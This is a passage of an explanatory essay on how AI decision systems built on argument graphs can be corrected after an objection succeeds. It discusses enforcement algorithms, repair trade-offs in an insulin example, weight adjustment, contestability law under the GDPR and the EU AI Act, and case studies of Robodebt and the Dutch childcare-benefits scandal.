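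## How is an argument graph corrected after a successful objection?

After a reviewer spots the wrong label on D, somebody still has to change the specification, and a change that gets the diabetic her insulin may do harm in other cases.

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) describe what is needed to correct a system by objecting to it. The system needs a model that makes decisions, a method for explaining them, and a method of redress, which changes the model when an objection succeeds. The objector, who may be a person or another AI system, needs grounds for the objection. Both sides need a way to interact, such as a conversation or a formal exchange of messages.

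Their example is a bank that decides on loans with three rules:

1. Anyone who has a job and has taken no career breaks is continuously employed.
2. Anyone who is continuously employed gets the loan.
3. Anyone who is not continuously employed is refused.

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who has a job but once took a career break. Her objection can have any of three targets.

| Target | Example of an objection | Explanation the objector needs |
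| --- | --- | --- |
| One output | She should get the loan, because her employer encouraged the break for training | None, strictly, though it helps to know that the break was the reason |
| The reasoning behind it | Rules 1 and 3, as applied to her, penalise parental leave | The steps from her record to the refusal |
| The whole model | The bank's definition of continuous employment is too strict for everyone | The rules for all applicants |

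For the second target, she has to see that the bank treats any break as the end of continuous employment, because that is the step she disputes. It isn't enough to tell her that career breaks counted against her. As redress, Leofante and colleagues suggest an exception to rule 1 for training and parental leave. That would settle her case, but the bank would still refuse an applicant who took a year off to nurse a dying parent, and nobody has yet decided whether it should.

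They leave out objections to the input, since correcting a wrong record doesn't require changing the model. But that correction is the only one that matters to an applicant whose file shows a break she never took.

Leofante and colleagues argue that computational argumentation suits all these tasks, but concede that combining the existing pieces into a complete contestable system will take considerable engineering. Rago and colleagues complain of a lack of implementations, and of user studies to support the presumed benefits of argumentation in machine learning.

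### Making a chosen argument win

The main formal tool for redress is called enforcement, and it goes back to work by Ringo Baumann and Gerhard Brewka in 2010. Someone names the arguments that ought to be accepted, and a program looks for a change to the framework that gets them accepted. Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2017), in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation*, study a version in which the arguments stay the same and only the attacks change. Let R be the current set of attacks and T the set of arguments that should be accepted. The task is to find a new set of attacks R′ that gets T accepted and makes

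number of attacks removed from R + number of attacks added to R

as small as possible. In strict enforcement, T has to be exactly an accepted set. In non-strict enforcement, other arguments may be accepted along with it.

Getting a non-empty set of arguments T accepted is trivial if there is no requirement to change the graph as little as possible. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021) point out in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* that it is enough to delete every existing attack and have each member of T attack everything outside T. T is then accepted under all the usual semantics, but the graph no longer represents the original dispute.

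Adding arguments is nearly as powerful. Baumann and colleagues show that if no member of T attacks another, one new argument that attacks everything undesired is enough to get T accepted. If two members of T do attack each other, no addition will help, because the conflict between them remains. If the new arguments may not attack any of the old ones, then for several common semantics, additions cannot get T accepted unless it is already part of an accepted set.

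The program can even change the semantics instead of the graph, so a reader who compared the graph before and after would find no difference. In the case of the two diabetics who need a single dose, for example, switching from the grounded to the preferred semantics puts the argument for the first diabetic in one of the accepted sets. Baumann and colleagues compare such a change to moving a case from criminal to civil law, where the required evidence is different.

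Finding the smallest change can be hard, as Wallner and colleagues' results show:

| Semantics | T accepted, perhaps with other arguments | T exactly an accepted set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admissible sets | NP-complete | Quick |
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The quick case is easy to do by hand, by deleting any attacks between members of T and then adding one attack from T against each outsider that attacks T without being attacked in return. All of these changes are necessary, so no repair can use fewer. If other arguments may be accepted too, the program has to search for the combination of accepted arguments that requires the fewest changes. If T must be the exact result under the preferred semantics, the program must also make sure that no larger admissible set contains T.

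The result for grounded semantics is more surprising, because computing the accepted arguments under that semantics is quick. Baumann and colleagues explain that a single change in the right place can greatly enlarge the accepted set, but the right place isn't obvious.

These results probably matter less for small corrections than the table suggests. With 20 arguments, a program can test every change to one attack in 380 runs and every pair of such changes in about 72,000 more. The search becomes difficult when the smallest repair requires many changes, and the designers may then be better off rewriting the graph.

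### Five ways to give the diabetic her insulin

With D mislabelled "property", an audience that puts property first accepts {B, D}. The diabetic complains that she should have been allowed to take the insulin, and the operator agrees.

To make the repair, the operator could correct the label, delete D's attack on C, or delete B's attack on A. The operator could also add a new property argument E against B, for instance that the owner would gladly give the insulin away, or overrule the audience and rank life first.

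| Repair | Accepted set, property first | Accepted set, life first | Property first: may she take it if nobody can replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label D "life" | {A, C, D} | {A, B, D} | No |
| Delete D's attack on C | {A, C, D} | {A, C, D} | No |
| Delete B's attack on A | {A, B, D} | {A, B, D} | Yes |
| Add E against B | {A, D, E} | {A, D, E} | Yes |
| Rank life first for everyone | {A, B, D} | {A, B, D} | Yes |

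All five repairs get A accepted, so all five satisfy the diabetic. But the last three drop C, the argument that she may take the insulin if she replaces it. An audience that puts property first cares about that condition and never objected to it. If a shortage later makes replacement impossible, she may still take the insulin under these three repairs, although by this audience's priorities she should not.

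Deleting D's attack on C is a harder mistake to catch because it gives the right result for the audience that complained, even during a shortage. But it gives the wrong result for people who put life first. The faulty graph gave them the correct set {A, B, D}, in which D defeats C, the duty to replace the insulin. After the deletion, C is no longer defeated for them.

E has a different defect, which is that it may be false. No other argument attacks it, so the graph accepts it whether or not the owner would gladly give her insulin away. An operator who wants to close the complaint quickly can always invent an argument like this.

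The diabetic's objection establishes what the verdict should be but not which repair is right. The other two columns are tests that someone had to think of, and they help in choosing a repair because they add verdicts that the repaired graph must also reach. Only the first repair passes all three tests.

### The smallest change may be the wrong one

Limiting the size of a change, which seems a sensible way to avoid side effects, doesn't identify the right repair in the insulin case. If the operator asks only for A to be accepted when property ranks first, three single changes to the attacks each achieve this: deleting B's attack on A, deleting D's attack on C, and adding an attack from D to B. All three have size 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

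Choosing the repair that changes the fewest verdicts would lead the operator to the wrong repair here. Deleting B's attack on A changes {B, D} to {A, B, D}, which affects only the status of A. Correcting D's label is the right repair, but it changes the status of A, B and C, because the wrong label had made other verdicts wrong besides the one the diabetic complained about.

Asking for the whole set {A, C, D} doesn't solve the problem either. Standard enforcement works on Dung's frameworks, in which accepted arguments may not attack each other. Since D attacks C, the program has to delete that attack, and it needs no other change. It therefore returns this deletion as the only minimal repair, which spoils the result for people who put life first. The program can't make the correct repair, which changes a label, because Dung's frameworks have no labels. Before anyone uses enforcement on a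 value-based graph, the program should be able to edit labels and check the result under every ranking that matters.

Choosing the repair that adds the fewest attacks can also change the status of more arguments. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, relettered here, q and r both attack p, s attacks q and r, and t attacks s. The accepted set is {q, r, t}. To get p accepted, someone could add two attacks, with one new argument against q and another against r. A single new argument against t would also be enough, because s is then accepted and defeats both q and r. But this second repair also reverses the status of s and t, which the first leaves unchanged.

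Baumann and colleagues count attacks because an argument without any attacks adds nothing to a conflict. This is a reasonable measure of how much conflict has changed, but a better measure for repairing a specification would give extra weight to verdicts that people have already checked and approved. Wallner and colleagues' method could probably accommodate this. They give a solver two lists of conditions. The solver must satisfy all the conditions on the first list, which define what counts as acceptance, and break as few as possible on the second, which keep each attack as it is. A designer could move the conditions for undisputed attacks to the first list, so that the solver can't change those attacks.

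### Can a program work out the right priorities?

When an objection is about priorities, the operator may hope to infer them from the verdict the objector wants. Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024) developed a method for this in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*. The method takes a graph and a set of arguments that should be accepted, and lists the preferences between arguments that would produce that set.

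Their rules compare an accepted argument x with a rejected argument y:

- If y attacks x and no other accepted argument defends x, then x must be preferred to y.
- If x attacks y and y doesn't attack back, then y must not be preferred to x.
- If y attacks x but another accepted argument defends x, any preference between them will do.

In the insulin graph without labels, different sets of preferences can produce the verdict {B, D}. D attacks C, so D is either preferred to C or equal to it. B attacks A, so B is likewise either preferred to A or equal to it. C attacks B, but D defends B, so B may be preferred to C, equal to it, or less preferred. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sets of preferences. Someone who says only "B and D should win" has not said which of the 12 they hold, and those 12 could lead to different verdicts in another case.

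The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of arguments, so Mahesar and colleagues also offer an approximate method. But an operator can use the idea without the full list. When two sets of preferences give different results in a realistic case, the operator can ask the objector about that case.

### Adjusting the weights

In gradual argumentation, an objector can ask for an argument to have a different numerical strength, rather than for a different set of accepted arguments. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs in which each argument has a starting score and each attack or support has a weight from 0 to 1, with 0 switching the link off. The problem is to find weights that give a chosen argument the desired strength.

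Their method measures how sensitive the argument's strength is to each weight. For a link with weight w, the sensitivity is approximately

(strength with weight w + ε − current strength) / ε,

with ε set to 0.00001. If the strength is too low, the program moves every weight a little in proportion to its sensitivity, keeps it between 0 and 1, and recalculates. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If it gets stuck, it starts again from different weights.

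A small invented example shows what this does. The claim that the diabetic may take the insulin starts at 0.5. One argument of strength 0.8 supports it (she will die without it), and one of strength 0.6 attacks it (the insulin is not hers). Both links have weight 0.5. Under the DF-QuAD rule,

final strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55.

Suppose the objector wants 0.65. The weight of the support could be raised to 0.75, which treats the danger to her life as more relevant, or the weight of the attack could be cut to about 0.17, which treats the owner's property as less relevant. Yin and colleagues' method changes both weights in proportion to their sensitivities, which are 0.4 and −0.3, so they end up at 0.66 and 0.38. If the objector's complaint was that the system ignored the danger to her life, the method has also reduced the weight of the owner's claim, which she never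 disputed.

Some strengths cannot be reached by changing the weights of supports and attacks. For graphs without cycles, Yin and colleagues prove that an argument is strongest when every support in the graph has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when the attacks on it have weight 1 and the supports for it have weight 0, while the rest of the graph keeps its supports at 1 and its attacks at 0. Under the semantics they consider, every strength between these two is attainable.

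This test can show that an objection needs a different kind of repair. In their illustration, a system rates a film at 0.827 and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. The published sensitivities are tiny. Switching off the support from the acting, the most influential link, lowers the rating only to 0.802. By a rough calculation, switching off the support from the film's themes as well, and raising the one attack to full weight, would still leave it at about 0.78. No choice of weights gives this user 0.3, so someone would have to change the film's starting score or add an argument.

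The experiments used random graphs. In the first, the graphs had between 10 and 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size and three semantics. The target was always halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths. The method reached it every time, averaging under 1.5 seconds in every setting. In the second experiment, the graphs imitated small neural networks with up to 65 arguments and 904 links. The method again reached every target, and averaged 12.5 seconds in the slowest setting.

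Because a halfway target is always attainable, these results show only that the search works well when a solution exists. No objector took part, so the results don't show that the new weights reflect anybody's reasons. Yin and colleagues leave two things to future work: user studies and the problem of meeting several desired strengths at once. Solving that problem seems especially important for specifications, because it would let the designer protect verdicts that are already right.

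### Who decides whether the objection is sound?

An enforcement program starts from the verdict someone wants. Baumann and colleagues introduce it with the example of a debater looking for a move that would get her own arguments accepted, but it would serve her opponent equally well. If the insulin's owner complained instead of the diabetic, the program could find a repair that rejects A. Something outside the program has to determine which complaint deserves a repair.

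In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) propose testing objections against the rules that govern the organisation using the system. They distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that the decision was acceptable. For example, a bank may explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age. To justify the refusal, it would have to show that its use of age complies with its policy and the law, for example because the loan would run past her retirement.

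The test is a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the system. The representative starts with a bare claim, such as "Your loan should be rejected." The applicant can deny it without giving a reason, which works like asking why, and the representative must then give an argument. For example, the representative might say that the applicant can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She could reply that she qualifies because she is under 25 and unemployed. If the terms of the loan contain that exception, her argument is stronger. Bare claims are the weakest arguments, and those based on observed facts, such as the date on an identity card, are generally the strongest. If the representative runs out of strong enough arguments, the appeal succeeds, and the representative may have a duty to change the system.

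According to Dignum and colleagues, a person can object that a decision is unfair, that the facts are wrong, that the system treated a similar person differently, or that it misclassified something. In their example of misclassification, a system assumes that someone's children are dependants when they are adults.

The diabetic's best objection is of this kind. She can say that the system counted her poverty as a matter of property, when her life is at stake. This is far more useful to the operator than a complaint that the decision was unfair, because it identifies the label as the fault. Of the five repairs, only relabelling D answers it. Leofante and colleagues want objectors to have grounds so that their objections are acceptable, but the operator can also use those grounds to work out what to repair, and loses that information by recording only the verdict the objector wants.

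The proposal leaves much of the power with the organisation. Dignum and colleagues say that for an automatic or computer-aided process, the organisation would need a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows. A bank could leave off its list the complaint that two similar applicants got different answers, and no such complaint would succeed. They reply that people could contest the list too, and that outside auditors could examine it. These checks help only if somebody other than the bank can order a change. Even a process run honestly tests whether a decision follows the rules, so it will uphold a decision that correctly follows a bad rule unless the objector can challenge the rule itself.

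They published the proposal in a conference track for speculative ideas. They mention a prototype arbitration system but say the approach still needs empirical validation, so it is unknown how often such a process would reach the right decision.

### Correcting a learned reward instead

Suppose a learned reward model gives too low a score to a robot that takes the insulin for a poor diabetic. The model has no label that engineers could correct, so they would collect new comparisons in which people prefer that action, then retrain the model or fine-tune it (continue its training on a small amount of new data). The model may then score the diabetic's case correctly, but the training changes many weights, and the engineers can't tell from the weights which other scores have changed.

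More targeted repairs exist for some neural networks. Leofante and colleagues describe FIND, a tool for models that sort texts into categories. For certain neurons, it shows users a cloud of the words associated with each one. Users can disable a neuron that seems to respond to the wrong thing, and the tool then fine-tunes the model to do without it. This has reduced bias in such models. The word clouds give people something to object to, but they are much vaguer than the label on D.

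Retraining has one advantage over editing a graph. If the engineers collect comparisons from many poor patients in different emergencies, the model may learn to handle similar cases that nobody complained about. Correcting D's label affects only disputes that involve D, so the same mistake in another argument would remain until someone found it.

Correcting a graph is also more like retraining a neural network when the graph has numerical weights. Yin and colleagues' method uses sensitivities to adjust the weights, much as neural network training does, and in a graph with 904 links it may change hundreds of weights to satisfy one objection. A reviewer can read each new weight but would struggle to say what the graph now implies about property that it didn't before.

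When an unweighted graph makes the decisions itself, the operator can check a repair much more thoroughly than engineers can check a retrained reward model. In the insulin graph, a program can compare the verdicts before and after the change for both rankings, with and without a shortage, and show the operator every difference. Engineers can check a retrained reward model only on the cases for which they have comparisons.

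## Does a right to challenge lead to correction in practice?

Software can check a repair to an argument graph against every case the graph covers, but the operator still has to accept the objection and make the repair. Argument-based agents have no public record of complaints, so the nearest evidence comes from automated decisions about welfare payments, credit and online posts. This evidence helps predict what happens after someone notices an error, because an operator can ignore a sound objection to a graph as easily as one to a benefits formula. It is much less useful for predicting whether people would notice an error in a graph.

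### Designing for challenge

A diabetic in a coma can't appeal against a robot's refusal to fetch insulin, so someone else needs to object before the robot reaches her house. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) say AI systems should be open to human intervention at every stage, including design. They reviewed papers from 2016 to 2021 and identified five features that make a system contestable. The right-hand column applies these features to the robot.

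| Feature | What it could mean for the robot |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in safeguards | An outside program repeats each decision, and a person looks at any disagreement |
| Control over decisions | The user can overrule the robot or tell it something it doesn't know |
| Explanations | The robot reports which attack failed and which ranking stopped it |
| Requests for human review | The user can ask the operator to reconsider a refusal |
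| Tools for scrutiny | A patients' group can run its own cases through the graph |

Alfrink and colleagues also list six practices for developers, such as letting people argue over modelling choices during development, checking quality after release, and accepting third-party oversight. One paper they review argues that a "human in the loop" is not enough if the person affected can't exchange arguments with whoever controls the system. On that view, that person needs a justification as well as an explanation, as Dignum and colleagues define those terms.

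The framework collects what researchers recommend, and Alfrink and colleagues present it as a starting point for testing. It doesn't show that systems with these features end up with fewer errors.

### What the law gives an objector

Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to contest some decisions that significantly affect them and that a machine made alone. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 on how much a person may learn about such a decision before contesting it.

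The case concerned an Austrian customer, CK in the judgment, who was turned down for a mobile phone contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. The assessment treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Yet the information the company later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that led to each value. So that she could verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year.

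The EU judges, by contrast, held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, chiefly so that she can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its system is too complicated to explain. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the result that led to the refusal differed from the one it sent her.

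By this reasoning, an operator who only published a graph of 400 arguments would probably not explain a decision to anyone. A short dispute about the one argument that mattered would come much closer to explaining it.

The judges added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Leofante and colleagues think that such explanations give people little basis for a challenge. Suppose a company tells a customer that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two more years. She now knows what would have changed the result, but not why the company thinks that moving house makes people worse at paying bills. They also object that these methods ignore the possibility that the decision was wrong, for instance because the data were wrong. The GDPR partly addresses this through a separate right for people to check the data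 held about them.

If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases. The same arrangement might suit Alcaraz's taxi, since an outsider could inspect the manufacturer's arguments without making them public.

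The ruling settles what CK may know. It doesn't require that her objection succeed, or that the company change its scoring for other customers if it does. The right itself may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a proposal under which Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

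Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similar effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it gives her only an explanation, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision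 effectively.

Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. How much use anyone can make of Article 86 before December 2027 is therefore unclear. Systems already on the market by then may stay outside the Act until their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

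### A rule that fits in a sentence

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that being able to read a rule is not always enough to get it corrected quickly. The scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and its central rule, which officials call income averaging, was to assume that people had earned their income evenly over time.

In an invented example, a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She receives 500 dollars a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above 200 in that fortnight. Averaging her income over the year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to 100 dollars. The calculation therefore produces a debt of 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Anyone with irregular work can understand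 the mistake.

Government lawyers identified a legal problem before the scheme began in 2015. In June 2014 the Department of Human Services described the plan in a minute that did not mention legislation as an obstacle. According to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, the separate Department of Social Services asked for legal advice and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The later official inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

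APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, recounts that the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. People also challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and inquiries by several oversight agencies. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and it ended in 2020.

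The number of people harmed depends on who counts as a victim. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the government recovered more than 750 million dollars from nearly 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims and says that ministers dismissed or ignored warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The government was describing its political opponents, but the tribunal decisions support the basic complaint that people had objected successfully long before the scheme stopped.

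The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry set up in 2022, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the method "patently unreliable" and described "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The rule was easy to state, but some of the people running the scheme hid the best argument against it, so a published argument graph would have shown the rule without the attack that the lawyers had found.

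Legibility did help somewhat. The lawyers could object to averaging while it was still only a proposal. If the department had proposed to train a neural network on old fraud cases, the lawyers could have questioned its purpose and its data, but they would have had no rule to compare with the legislation. Legibility also let the tribunals reject the averaging method itself, as well as the sum that one person supposedly owed.

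The process failed between a successful objection and a repair. In the errors-left formula, n(1 − dr), even perfect detection (d = 1) removes no errors if r, the share of correct repairs, is zero. Each tribunal decision could correct one person's debt while the department kept using the rule for everyone else. Once a tribunal had rejected averaging, officials could have searched their records for every other debt that depended on it.

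### An opaque score beside a readable rule

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It used a self-learning model to pick out applications for closer checks, and the model gave each application a risk score without reasons. Parents whose applications it selected had no way to find out what to dispute.

But some of the worst harm came from a rule that people could read. Under the authority's strict interpretation of the law, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their share of the childcare costs could be required to repay the entire allowance, even if the missing amount was small. Opening the model to inspection would not have changed that rule. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

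The two cases therefore don't make a clean comparison between a legible system and an opaque one. They also come from countries with different laws and politics, and both are famous because correction took so long. A readable but faulty rule that officials withdrew after a week of complaints would not have led to a royal commission. The cases can't be used to estimate how often openness leads to prompt correction, but Robodebt does show that a readable rule can stay in force despite years of correct objections.

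They also suggest that an operator's promise to listen achieves little by itself. Robodebt faced tribunals, outside inquiries and public critics, but a person who objects to an argument graph may have none of these. Whoever hears the objection needs the power both to reverse the individual decision and to change the specification for everyone.

### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

Leofante and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Yurrita and co-authors as evidence that contestability can also affect how fair people think an AI system is. Alfrink and colleagues report a similar idea from earlier work, that giving people a voice makes decisions seem fairer, particularly to those with little power.

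Perceived fairness matters for legitimacy, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose an operator listens to the diabetic explain her situation, then confirms the refusal because D still has the wrong label. She may think the process was fair, but the next poor diabetic will get the same wrong answer. Another user may resent a refusal that was correct because the robot would otherwise have taken a neighbour's last dose.

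An experiment on correction would have to count how many wrong and right decisions were reversed on appeal, and how often the operator changed the rule behind a wrong decision. People could rate an appeals process as fair on a questionnaire even if it reversed no decisions and changed no rules. Such a process might even delay correction if people who feel heard stop complaining.

### What does a reversal rate measure?

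Content moderation produces far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post, and to report how many of those decisions they reverse. The share of appeals that succeed isn't a reliable estimate of the share of all decisions that were wrong, because most people don't appeal and those who do aren't a random sample.

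Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong. Let w be the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, v the share of rightly treated people who appeal, and c the share of appealed errors that reviewers recognise. If reviewers never reverse a correct decision, then

reversal rate = e·w·c / (e·w + (1 − e)·v).

Appeals correct only a share w·c of wrong decisions, because an error remains if the person doesn't appeal or the reviewer misses it.

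Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly, and 2% of the people whose posts it rightly removed appeal. The table shows the results for different values of the other two quantities.

| Wrongly treated people who appeal | Appealed errors that reviewers recognise | Reversal rate | Share of all errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | All | 21% | 10% |
| 10% | Half | 10% | 5% |
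| 1% | All | 2.6% | 1% |

The platform makes 50,000 wrong removals in every row, yet the reversal rate varies from 2.6% to 21%. The reversal rate is about four times the true error rate in the first row, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal, and about half the true rate in the last row, because they are less likely to. The pattern in the last row could occur if the people the system treats worst also have the least time or confidence to complain.

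A falling reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. The platform may be making fewer mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more reluctant to admit them. A high rate may show that reviewers are doing their job, but it still excludes everyone who gave up on appealing.

To estimate the error rate, the platform would have to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody appealed. The operator of an argument-based agent should do the same. If the operator investigates only complaints, it will not hear about a neighbour who went without insulin and never found out that the robot had taken her last dose.
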